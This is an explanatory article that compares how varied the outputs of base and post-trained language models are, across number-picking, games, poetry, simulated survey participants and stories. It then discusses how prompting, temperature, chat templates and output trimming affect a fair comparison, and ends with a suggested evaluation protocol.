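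Reinforcement learning on a base model's own samples can mostly just reweight what the model already writes, while SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add something new. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and it performed well above its base model at every $k$ they tried. In Olmo 3, SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B caused the steepest loss of variety of any stage, yet the resulting model solved 95.7% of the HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, against 14.0% for the base model.

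## Does the gap remain on tasks where every answer is acceptable?

When a model is asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all eleven answers are equally good, and a program can check whether an output is one of them. A quality filter therefore removes only the outputs that don't give a number in the range. If a base model's remaining answers are still more evenly spread than a tuned model's, the difference can't come from failed samples. Stories and maths problems are less suited to this test, because sorting good stories from bad ones takes a judge whose standards are open to dispute, and correct answers to a maths problem all end in the same number.

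This argument works best when the base model nearly always gives a valid answer. If only one in forty attempts is valid, the few answers left after filtering may not represent the model's behaviour. A fair choice gives each number a probability of 1/11, so researchers can also measure how far a model is from that distribution instead of assuming that more variety is better.

### Picking a number

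West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They compared the base model with four models tuned from it. Three came from the Tulu 3 project, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta tuned.

West and Potts sampled each model until they had 1,500 valid numbers and discarded every output that did not follow the instruction. They describe the discarded share as small for every model but give no figures. Their score compares $O_n$, the number of times a model gave the answer $n$, with the expected count $E = 1500/11 \approx 136$:

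$$\chi^2 = \sum_{n=0}^{10}\frac{(O_n - E)^2}{E}$$

A random source scores about 10 on average, and a model that always answered 7 would score 15,000. The base models scored worse than the random source, and the tuned models' scores were at least roughly ten times higher than the base models'. The SFT model was the least skewed of the tuned models, while Llama 3.1 Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning probably amplified a preference that came from pretraining.

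Raising the temperature did not close the gap. For each tuned 8-billion-parameter model, West and Potts used the lowest of five temperatures, from 1 to 3, that made its next-token entropy at least as high as the base model's. Even then, the tuned models were further from uniform than the base models. West and Potts conclude that the extra randomness had moved probability onto invalid outputs instead of spreading it more evenly over the valid ones.

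The unreported share of invalid outputs is the weak point of this test, and a later study measured it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, skipped sampling and calculated the probability that a model writes each number and then stops. The sum of these probabilities is the share of valid output. Dividing by that sum gives $p_n$, the model's spread over the valid numbers, and the score is its total variation distance from uniform:

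$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|p_n - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

The distance is 0 when a model's answers are spread uniformly. For numbers from 1 to 30, a model that always gives the same answer scores the maximum of 0.967. The table shows seven of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari compared on this range.

| Model | Valid share, base model | Distance, base model | Distance, tuned model |
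|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 99.5% | 0.063 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 0.107 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.4% | 0.110 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.8% | 0.196 | 0.946 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 87.6% | 0.145 | 0.260 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6% | 0.135 | 0.966 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 34.1% | 0.178 | 0.964 |

All 15 tuned models were less uniform than their base models. In the first four rows, the filter removed less than 5% of the base model's output, so failures can't account for the difference. Sampling settings explain little of it either, since a top-p of 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

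Tuning did not push all the models toward the same number. The probability of 17, which people often cite as a typical "random" choice, rose in ten pairs and fell in five. But the tuned models rarely gave some of the same numbers. Base models gave 10 and 20 about as often as a uniform choice would, while tuned models gave them at about 6% of that rate. Base models gave 1 and 30 about a third as often as the numbers between them, and tuned models almost never gave either. Tuning therefore narrowed the range of acceptable answers the models gave, since 20 is as good a random choice as 17.

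A model can have a low distance even when little of its output is valid. The excluded Mistral 7B base model had the lowest distance in the study, 0.061, but only 2.7% of its output was a bare number in the range. Sixteen samples from it would contain 0.4 valid numbers on average. The tuned Gemma 3 4B model answers 17 practically every time, so 16 samples would contain one distinct valid number, and it would score higher on distinct valid outputs per sample. Tuned models can also have a low valid share. Ansari excluded the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B because at most 2.6% of its output was valid.

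Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw from stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another. Across five such targets, the average distance from the target was larger for tuned models than for their base models, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. It also rose at every stage of OLMo 2's post-training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. However, all three base models in the first comparison missed both of the uneven five-option targets by a wide margin, and on the 70/30 target the tuned Llama model was much closer than its base model (0.02 against 0.15).

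### Ten numbers in one reply

West and Potts also asked for ten random numbers at once. They discarded any list that was too short or contained anything other than whole numbers from 0 to 10. Over many lists, all the models came closer to using each number equally often. The three 70-billion-parameter Tulu models did better than the base model, scoring between 18.3 and 22.9 against its 29.2 (lower is better).

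The lists were less random than these scores suggest. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only about one list in 650 should have none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models but zero for every tuned model.

Avoiding repeats is a mistake if the user wants random numbers but helps if the user wants variety. A list of ten without repeats covers ten of the eleven numbers, while a random list of ten covers 6.8 on average. Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-4o. Its average distance from the stated probabilities was 0.52 when it drew one answer per call, and 0.03 when it wrote out a set of examples or the probabilities in a single reply. The narrowing that these studies find across separate samples therefore does not show that the tuned model has lost the other answers.

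### Games that punish a favourite move

A computer can generate random numbers without a language model, so West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose each move with probability one third. In their version of hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places and an opponent searches one.

Each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the model's next-token probabilities. The program added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each move, then rescaled the totals to sum to 1, which removed any probability that a base model gave to unrelated text. It then countered the likeliest move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

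| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

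The base model did best in all four comparisons, although it fell well short of random play. SFT lowered its score by only four to six points at rock-paper-scissors, but by about 50 at hide-and-seek. Tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

The opponent's estimate could have favoured the base models. If a base model began its reply with something other than a move, the next-token probabilities would predict its move less well, and the opponent would counter it less often. The effect was probably small, because the base models' most likely move typically had a probability near 0.5 and they lost 48% and 49% of their rounds, about as many as they would lose to an accurate opponent.

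### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts's last test was poetry, where not every answer is acceptable. They asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics and kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each. They filtered only by length, and the number of attempts did not affect the score.

People then compared pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness or overall preference, in separate sets of comparisons. Each contest had 15 poems on one topic, five each from the base model, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the full Tulu model. A statistical model turned 60 comparisons into a ranking. With four topics, each quality had four winners.

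| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the judgements used in preference tuning follow the same pattern, they would favour pleasant poems but not original ones.

The base model's poems also had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. An odd or clumsy poem can seem original because it is unlike the others, so the originality contest may partly reward failures, as raw diversity scores do. One base poem about sleep includes the line "Teach me to be kind and unhard, to sleep," which readers could call inventive or broken. The rankings are rough, since with 60 comparisons among 15 poems, each poem appeared in only eight on average.

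The contests judged single poems, not how much one model's poems differ from each other. The printed examples suggest that the models differ in this too. All five of Llama 3.1 Instruct's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", while the base model's five open in five different ways. Several of the base model's poems are competent, so some of their variety would remain after a sensible quality filter.

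### Simulated people

Psychologists have considered using language models in place of human participants, which works only if the models' answers vary as people's do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this by asking which colour people associate with a word such as "chalk" or "fame", a question with no wrong answer.

Answers can vary in a population for two reasons. Everyone may be equally unsure and pick a different colour each time, or each person may have a settled view that differs from other people's. To separate the two, an earlier study had asked human participants for a colour twice for each of 199 words. Murthy and colleagues did the same with 150 simulated participants per model, created by raising the temperature or by adding text to the prompt, such as a description of a person. For each word, they compared the distance between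 one participant's two colours, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$, with the average distance between different participants' colours, $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$:

$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of participants. Human participants averaged 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units between the two distances, and no model's average was close to theirs.

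The formula as printed takes the absolute difference for each participant before averaging, so noise can raise the score even when the participants are identical. Suppose every participant picks at random between the same two colours, 100 units apart. Half will pick the same colour twice, for an internal distance of 0, and half will pick both, for a distance of 100. The population distance is about 50, so every participant is 50 away from it, which gives a score of 35. A drop in the score after tuning may therefore partly be a drop in noise. However, the paper's plots of the two distances show every model near the line where they are equal, which supports the conclusion that the simulated people barely differed from one another.

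A second task asked which of two animals, or which of two American politicians, is more similar to a third. The score was the estimated probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Human participants scored 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower and did not show the greater disagreement about politicians that humans did.

Murthy and colleagues chose five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to isolate the effect of preference tuning. The table compares the preference-tuned models with their partners.

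| Partner | Preference-tuned model | Colours | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | similar or lower | generally lower |
| Mistral Instruct | Zephyr | similar or lower | generally lower |
| Gemma Instruct | Zephyr Gemma | not lower when temperature varied | an exception to the drop |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | partner excluded | generally lower |
| Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | partner excluded | partner excluded |

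In a regression over all the conditions, preference tuning lowered the colour score by 0.495, a significant effect but a small one compared with the human score of 15.82. Some words were exceptions, such as "skin", for which OpenChat and Starling gave a wider range of tones than the human participants, who mostly chose lighter ones.

The study dropped any model with 70% or more invalid responses, which removed Llama 2, the only comparison model with no post-training, from both tasks. Every remaining comparison is between two tuned models. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, a summary of the work, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) say that preference tuning flattens diversity compared with "base or instruction fine-tuned counterparts". The evidence supports only the comparison with instruction fine-tuned models. Some pairs also combine models from separate projects that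 started from the same base model, so differences in their SFT data may account for part of the gap.

### Newer models and human answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with human answers. They calculated the probability each model gave to every valid answer, rescaled these to sum to 1, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the distribution of human answers. On questions from international opinion surveys, the divergence was higher in the tuned version of each model, rising from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen, and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama.

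The paper reports that tuned models did worse on all seven datasets, but its figures include one exception in 21 comparisons. On random draws from an imaginary urn, the tuned Llama model scored 0.086 and the base model 0.124, where lower is better. The base models kept their lead after the filter removed invalid answers. However, they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so a researcher who sampled them with the same prompts would have to discard about half the replies.

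Newer chat models have not clearly solved the problem. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found that, on a word-fluency task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a more varied vocabulary than more recent Anthropic models, and that letting a model think before answering reduced variability. Using a randomly chosen model for each simulated participant did not help, because the models used largely the same words. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), no model matched the human balance between common and unusual word associations. Both papers compare models with people rather than with base models, so they can't show whether tuning caused the shortfall. Ansari's models have at most 8 billion parameters, and many companies don't release the base versions of their commercial models, so the largest current systems remain untested.

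### From closed answers to ideas

A model picks a number in one or two tokens, so a strong preference there decides the whole answer. A story involves hundreds of choices, so a tuned model's stories might all open with the same word but have different plots, or share a plot but differ in every sentence. The number and game results show that tuning can concentrate a model on a few of many equally good answers, but they don't show how much this happens in stories or essays.

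Matching the spread of human answers is also a different goal from producing many usable ideas. Suppose that 90% of people associate a word with gold and 1% with each of ten other colours. Sixteen samples from a model that matched these percentages would contain 2.5 different colours on average. A model that chose evenly among the eleven colours would average 8.6, which is better for a designer who wants suggestions but worse for a psychologist who wants to simulate people.

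The *Spectrum Tuning* study tested base and tuned models on 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and counted the distinct valid answers in 100 samples. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, the base models averaged 5.8 and the tuned models 11.7, although the base models matched human answers better. When the prompt contained three example answers instead, the base models averaged 37.2 and the tuned models 21.5.

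## How should a base model be prompted in a fair comparison?

Adding three example answers to the prompt reversed the ranking of base and tuned models in the *Spectrum Tuning* study, and a similar reversal can occur with stories. Shypula and colleagues prompted each model in three ways: with the instruction alone, with two worked examples followed by the instruction, and with two examples and a request to reason before writing. The table compares the Llama 3.1 base models with the Tulu 3 models trained with PPO. The weighted score averages quality × quality × dissimilarity over pairs of stories, and all figures are out of 100.

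| Size | Prompt | Base: quality | Base: dissimilarity | Base: weighted score | Tuned: weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Instruction alone | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 19.0 |
| 8B | Two examples | 28.7 | 71.1 | 6.3 | 19.1 |
| 8B | Two examples, reasoning | 37.9 | 74.3 | 11.8 | 18.5 |
| 70B | Instruction alone | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| 70B | Two examples | 40.7 | 67.8 | 10.1 | 18.6 |
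| 70B | Two examples, reasoning | 52.4 | 69.2 | 17.8 | 19.6 |

At 70 billion parameters, the base model is slightly ahead of the tuned model when prompted with the instruction alone, but far behind it when given two examples. Two research teams could choose different prompts in good faith and publish opposite conclusions.

Shypula and colleagues always compare models that received the same prompt, and they pool all three kinds of prompt in their significance tests. Their overall finding, that tuned models score higher than base models on effective diversity, therefore includes runs in which the prompt hurt the base model. If each model gets its best prompt, the 70B models score almost the same, at 18.0 and 19.6, but the 8B models still differ widely, at 11.8 and 19.1.

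### Why a poor prompt can favour either side

Suppose that a base model's good stories have a pairwise similarity of 0.8, and that a failed sample has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. If a share $f$ of the samples fails, a random pair contains two good stories with probability $(1-f)^2$. The expected embedding distance over all samples is

$$0.9 - 0.7(1-f)^2$$

and the weighted score, with quality set to 1 for a story and 0 for a failure, is $0.2(1-f)^2$.

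| Share of samples that fail | Embedding distance, all samples | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The good stories are equally varied in every row, but when the prompt makes half the samples fail, the raw score more than triples and the weighted score falls by three quarters. A researcher could therefore use a careless prompt to argue that tuning destroys variety, by reporting the raw score, or that the lost variety was worthless, by reporting the weighted score.

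The distance among the good stories alone stays at 0.20 in every row, so it is the least sensitive of the three to the failure rate. The prompt can still affect it by changing what the good stories are like.

### The instruction alone

The simplest prompt is the one that a user would type into a chatbot:

> Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle.

Giving both models the same text looks fair, but post-training taught only the tuned model to treat it as a request.

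How much the prompt matters depends on the base model. In the story task, average quality with the instruction alone was 19.7 for the Llama 2 7B base model, 22.9 for Llama 2 70B, 32.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 56.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. An older or smaller base model may therefore need more than an instruction to write as well as it can, while a large recent one can follow a plain instruction fairly often. Results for one generation of base models may not hold for the next, even with identical prompts.

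Prompting with the instruction alone is still worth testing because it shows what a base model does when the user puts no effort into the prompt, but it can't measure how much usable variety the model can produce.

### The opening of a document

A base model continues text, so a researcher can write the opening of a document in which the desired answer would come next. An invented example for the same story is:

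```
THE HARBOUR REVIEW
New fiction, issue 12

The Bottle
A lighthouse keeper finds a message in a bottle.
A complete short story.

```

After this opening, a story is much more likely to follow than a list of competition rules. A new instruction is also less likely, because nothing in the text looks like an exercise sheet.

Lake and colleagues used a minimal version of this approach as their plain prompt, with one heading each for the question and answer. These headings make an answer likely but do little to control its length or quality, and the Llama 2 base model's answers to the disputed questions were short and mostly unhelpful. Short answers are common on web pages that list questions and answers, so the model may have been imitating its sources well.

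A more detailed prompt should reduce failures, but each detail also affects what kind of story the successful samples tell. Mentioning a literary magazine makes literary fiction more likely and science fiction less likely. Naming an author could pull every sample towards one style, and mentioning a prize could favour the kind of story that wins prizes. The lost variety would include good stories of other kinds as well as off-topic text.

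One remedy is to write several frames, such as a magazine, a children's anthology and a writers' forum, and divide the samples among them. The researcher's choice of frames adds variety, so the tuned model should receive a matching set of instructions. Neither Shypula and colleagues nor Lake and colleagues tested elaborate frames on stories, so the size of these effects is unknown.

### Worked examples

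With a few-shot prompt, the researcher shows the model several finished cases and leaves the last one open:

```
Premise: A baker inherits a fishing boat.
Story: [a complete story]

Premise: A girl hears music from an unplugged radio.
Story: [a complete story]

Premise: A lighthouse keeper finds a message in a bottle.
Story:
```

Example answers in the prompt show the base model what kind of text comes next, how long it should be and where it ends. The *Spectrum Tuning* figures suggest that this can help a great deal on tasks with short answers. Copying can't explain the gain, because the prompt contained only three example answers, and repeating them could account for at most three of the 37.2 distinct answers the base models gave on average.

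On stories, however, adding two examples to the prompt lowered quality for all four base models that Shypula and colleagues tested, by between 1.6 and 15.4 points. The examples also made each model's stories less similar to one another, which raised its raw diversity rating. The weighted scores still fell, by 44% for the 70B Llama 3.1 model.

The examples may be the cause. Shypula and colleagues describe their few-shot examples as simple, hand-written and the same for every problem. After two plain pieces, the most likely continuation is a third, so a base model that follows the pattern will write at the level of the examples. Repeated four-word phrases also became rarer in the output of all four base models, perhaps because the examples made the stories shorter or stopped the models from looping. The paper does not include the story prompts or report story lengths, so these explanations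 are guesses.

Asking for reasoning before the story raised quality by 3.8 to 6.4 points for three of the four base models, compared with the instruction alone. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, quality fell by 3.7 points and the weighted score barely changed. All four models had their highest dissimilarity with this prompt, perhaps because writing a plan first commits each sample to a different story.

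Examples also affect tuned models. For the 8B Tulu 3 model after PPO, two examples raised dissimilarity from 24.8 to 33.1 and lowered quality from 90.7 to 85.5. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, quality fell from 69.4 to 36.3. A comparison that gives examples only to the base model therefore misses an effect that could raise or lower the tuned model's scores.

### When samples copy the examples

A base model can reuse the examples in its prompt. It may copy a story word for word, change a few names, or borrow the plot. A quality judge may well pass the result, since someone wrote the original to be good.

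Copying from the examples in the prompt can lower or raise raw diversity. Sixteen samples that all borrow from one example will look alike, while samples that borrow from several may look varied even though the model added little of its own. In both cases, the measured diversity partly reflects the prompt writer's choice of examples.

The programming prompts printed in Shypula and colleagues' paper contain two examples. One squares a number, and the other counts how many times a number can be halved before it drops below 1. If a base model copies the halving function, the copy runs and counts as a valid program with its own behaviour when the new task also supplies a single number, but it crashes when the task supplies a list of tuples. Copying therefore raises the score on some tasks and lowers it on others.

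The squaring example also has a bug as printed. The function's argument is N but its body uses n, which Python treats as a different name, so an exact copy would crash on every task.

The printed prompts also conflict with the described test. According to the appendix, the team instructs models to return their outputs, and a script collects what each function returns. But the instruction in the printed templates is to print the result and return nothing. If the team used both as described, a program that followed the template would fail the test, and examples that print their results would make such programs more likely. The team may have used different templates from the printed ones, but anyone reusing the printed ones would need to check this first.

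A researcher can easily check for copying by measuring the longest run of words that each sample shares with any example, and setting aside samples above a limit. Using different examples for different test prompts also helps, because a weakness in one example then affects only a few results. Both steps should apply to the tuned model too.

### URIAL

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) introduced URIAL, a fixed few-shot prompt for making a base model answer like a chat assistant. According to Lake and colleagues, the paper showed that a base model prompted this way can match tuned models on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality.

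The version of the prompt that Lake and colleagues print begins with instructions describing a conversation between a person and a helpful, honest assistant. The assistant's answers should be detailed, well structured and engaging, and it may decline some controversial topics. Three questions with human-written answers follow. One is about how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a polite refusal. The other two are about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights and about common types of renewable energy. Both answers open with a greeting and contain a numbered list. The prompt ends with the new question and an empty space for its answer.

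On the disputed questions, URIAL raised the Llama 2 base model's scores on everything the judge rated:

| Quality, out of 5 | Base, plain prompt | Base with URIAL | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Clarity | 3.29 | 4.72 | 4.94 |
| Factuality | 2.30 | 3.64 | 4.26 |
| Depth | 1.49 | 3.18 | 4.48 |
| Engagement | 1.78 | 3.79 | 3.88 |

Part of the gain may come from overlap between the prompt and the test. Lake and colleagues also took their judging prompt from the URIAL work, and three of its criteria (clarity, depth and engagement) match qualities requested in URIAL's instructions. The overlap doesn't explain the improvement in helpfulness and factuality as easily.

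The URIAL answers were more alike than the plain base answers and less alike than the chat answers. Without any change to the model's weights, the prompt produced about a third of the chat model's extra word overlap on the disputed questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. Length may explain some of this, since the URIAL answers were about 5.5 times as long as the plain ones on the disputed questions and 1.75 times as long on the open-ended ones.

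The prompt also made the base model's stances on yes-or-no questions more consistent across samples. This could be partly because URIAL gives every sample the same assistant persona, examples in a shared format, and permission to decline controversial topics, which applies directly to the test's disputed questions. A researcher who uses URIAL measures how varied a base model is while it imitates one careful assistant, which is a narrower question than how varied it can be while giving acceptable answers.

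### Better answers at little cost in variety

Lake and colleagues tried several changes to URIAL to make the base model imitate Llama 2 Chat more closely. They first replaced the human-written answers with the chat model's. They then replaced the questions too, using the three questions in the dataset most similar to each test question, again with the chat model's answers. The table shows the results on the disputed questions.

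| Prompt for the Llama 2 base model | Helpfulness | Word overlap between answers | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain headings | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| URIAL, human-written answers | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| URIAL, answers from the chat model | 4.29 | 0.25 | 272 |
| Similar questions, answers from the chat model | 4.41 | 0.24 | 320 |
| Llama 2 Chat itself, for comparison | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |

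The best of these prompts closes 86% of the helpfulness gap between the plain base model and the chat model, but only 37% of the gap in word overlap. A base model can therefore become nearly as helpful as its tuned counterpart, by one judge's ratings, while keeping more of its variety across samples. The raw comparison with plain headings could not show this because so many of the answers it used were poor.

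When the examples are the chat model's answers, however, the base model is imitating the model it is supposed to be compared with, and it may pick up that model's habits. The results for the second pair of models in the study suggest that it does. The Mistral base model's answers overlapped by 0.24 with human-written examples and by 0.28 with examples from its own tuned version. Human-written examples are better for measuring what the base model contains.

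URIAL is also a poor fit for some tasks. Its examples show an assistant giving advice, so a base model asked for a story in the same format might reply with a greeting and a numbered list. For stories, the examples should be stories that differ from one another in form as well as subject.

### The tuned model's format

When developers post-train a tuned model, they wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Chat software adds the same markers automatically. Base models usually don't need them, so researchers comparing the two have to decide whether to keep the markers for the tuned model.

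Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that chat templates themselves cause diversity to collapse. This is plausible because post-training concentrates a model's probabilities on texts that begin with the template, so the narrowing may be strongest when the template is present.

Their own experiment tests another part of the format. They stopped the Think version of Olmo 3 from writing out its reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning block. This generally did not restore variety at any stage of post-training, as it should have if reasoning before answering had caused the narrowing. On stories, embedding distance rose by 0.046, which the team takes as a sign that reasoning imposes a kind of plot template. On instructions with checkable constraints, it rose by 0.025, compared with a gap of 0.153 between the base and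 Think models. Accuracy also fell, by 8% on those instructions and by 32% on the HumanEval programming problems.

The two findings are compatible, since removing the chat template can make a model's outputs somewhat more varied even if removing the reasoning block does not. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time cannot undo the collapse, but they tested only the removal of the reasoning block.

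The choice of template can also handicap a tuned model. Lake and colleagues say they prompted Llama 2 Chat the same way as the base model. In Shypula and colleagues' story task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 37.3 for quality and its base model scored 32.2, while the preference-tuned Tulu 3 models of the same size scored about 90. A widely used chat model should beat its base model by more than this. A missing or unsuitable template is one possible explanation, but Shypula and colleagues do not report the format each model received.

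A fair test would run the tuned model both with and without its chat template. If its answers are more varied without the template and just as good, the format causes part of the loss of variety, and a user could recover that part with a different prompt. If variety and quality both stay the same, the loss comes from the weights. The base model can be tested in a similar way by starting its answer with words an assistant would typically use. If its answers then become less varied, the cause is the assistant's manner of speaking, because the weights have not changed.

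### One temperature or each model's own

To keep their comparison controlled, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the Olmo 3 base model is 1. A shared temperature removes one difference between the models, but it can suit one model much better than another.

As a simplified case, suppose that at every step a base model gives 99% probability to a sensible token and 1% to one that ruins the answer. At temperature 1, only 5% of 300-token answers avoid the bad token. At temperature 0.6, the bad token's probability falls to about 0.05% per step, and 87% of answers avoid it. A top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1 would remove the bad token entirely, because the sensible one covers more than 95% of the probability.

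Real models spread their probability over many tokens, some of them unusual and good, so a lower temperature removes good variety along with errors. The shared setting of 0.6 probably lowered both the base model's failure rate and its raw diversity. At temperature 1, the gap between base and tuned models would then be larger on a raw diversity score, but it could be larger or smaller on a score that counts only acceptable outputs.

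Lake and colleagues sampled at an even lower temperature, 0.5, and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. The penalty should help base models most, because they are more prone to loops. In common software it also applies to words in the prompt, so it may discourage a base model from copying its examples. It pushes every model towards new words, which the word-overlap score measures.

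Shypula and colleagues found that their count of distinct valid programs falls when the temperature is too low or too high, so each model has a best setting in between. Comparing each model at its own best setting avoids having to choose a neutral shared temperature. But the best of many noisy results is partly luck, so trying 15 combinations of prompt and temperature for the base model and only one for the tuned model will bias the comparison toward the base model. Both models should get the same number of attempts, and the researcher should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

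Comparing the two models only at a single best setting also leaves out how they behave at other settings. Wang and colleagues show more of this behavior by plotting diversity against quality over several temperatures, and the same method would work equally well with several prompts.

### When to stop and what to keep

A tuned model ends its answer with a token that stops generation. A base model may finish a good story and then begin another, add reader comments, or write a new premise in the style of the examples. The researcher has to decide whether this extra text counts.

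Suppose six of 16 samples are clean stories, five are good stories with unrelated text after them, and five are failures. If the judge rejects any output with stray text, the success rate is 6/16, or 38%. If a rule cuts each output where the story ends, the success rate for the same samples is 11/16, or 69%.

Few-shot prompts make it easy to cut the output where the story ends, because the next "Premise:" marks that point. With URIAL, the next question heading marks it. A prompt with only the instruction provides no such marker, which is one more reason base models perform worst with it.

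Length limits cause a different problem. Lake and colleagues cut every output at 768 tokens. On the open-ended questions, the Llama 2 Chat answers averaged 552 words, or roughly 720 tokens at a typical 1.3 tokens per word, so the limit probably cut many of them short before they were measured. The base answers averaged 149 words and would rarely have reached the limit. Karouzos and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens, which avoids this problem but lets a base model that doesn't stop at the end of its answer continue for much longer.

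Evaluating generated programs requires extracting the code from the surrounding text, which Shypula and colleagues found especially hard with pretrained models. The Olmo 3 results show why this extraction step should be checked. Within 16 attempts, the base model solved 54.0% of the MBPP problems but only 14.0% of the HumanEval problems, although both are sets of short Python problems. A difference in difficulty could contribute to the gap, but so could a prompt that the base model misinterpreted or a tool that missed its programs. Reading a few dozen of the failed outputs would show which of these contributed.

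Tuned models' outputs need trimming as well. If every answer opens with the same friendly sentence and closes with the same offer of further help, the samples look more alike than their content is. Karouzos and colleagues already remove the Think model's reasoning before scoring, so they clean up one side of the comparison. The safest approach is to choose one trimming rule before looking at any results and apply it to every model. The rule should keep the first complete answer in an output rather than the best one, because choosing the best would give extra attempts to a model that writes several.

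### A protocol

The steps below are a synthesis of the evidence from these studies. None of the studies followed all of them.

1. **Decide what counts before writing any prompts.** Fix the quality filter, the diversity scores and the number of samples per prompt. Check that the instructions match the filter, so that a program that does what the prompt requests can pass.
2. **Set aside some prompts for tuning the set-up.** Use them to choose prompts and sampling settings, and leave them out of the final results.
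3. **Try several kinds of prompt on the base model.** Include the instruction alone, a document opening, and worked examples from the same task, with and without reasoning. For questions that call for advice or information, include URIAL.
4. **Give the tuned model the same number of attempts.** Run it with its chat template and without it, and with and without examples.
5. **Use good, varied, human-written examples.** Match their quality and length to the answers you want, run any code in them, and change them from one test prompt to the next. Report how many samples copy them.
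6. **Test several temperatures for each model.** Choose the best combination of prompt and temperature on the prompts from step 2, using a score that counts only acceptable outputs.
7. **Apply one set of rules for stopping and trimming.** Set the length limit high enough that few outputs from any model reach it, and report the share that do. Read at least 50 rejected outputs from each model to see whether the rules discarded good answers.
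8. **Report the parts separately.** Give the success rate, the raw diversity, the diversity among acceptable outputs and the number of distinct acceptable outputs per sample drawn.
9. **Show the results at each model's best setting and at one shared setting.** If the ranking changes between them, report that the result depends on the set-up, and give both rankings.

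## Does the answer depend on how the quality filter is set?

Even with a fair prompt and temperature, the researcher must decide what counts as good enough, and that choice can change which model looks more diverse. For programs, the tuned models still looked more diverse when Shypula and colleagues made the test stricter. For stories, the ranking can depend on how much credit a mediocre story gets and whether the judge's taste matches the taste that preference tuning teaches.

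### Moving the bar

Requiring a program to run without an error is a lenient filter, while requiring an output to be better than the average output is a strict one, at least for a base model. The models' diversity ranking can change more than once as the filter gets stricter.

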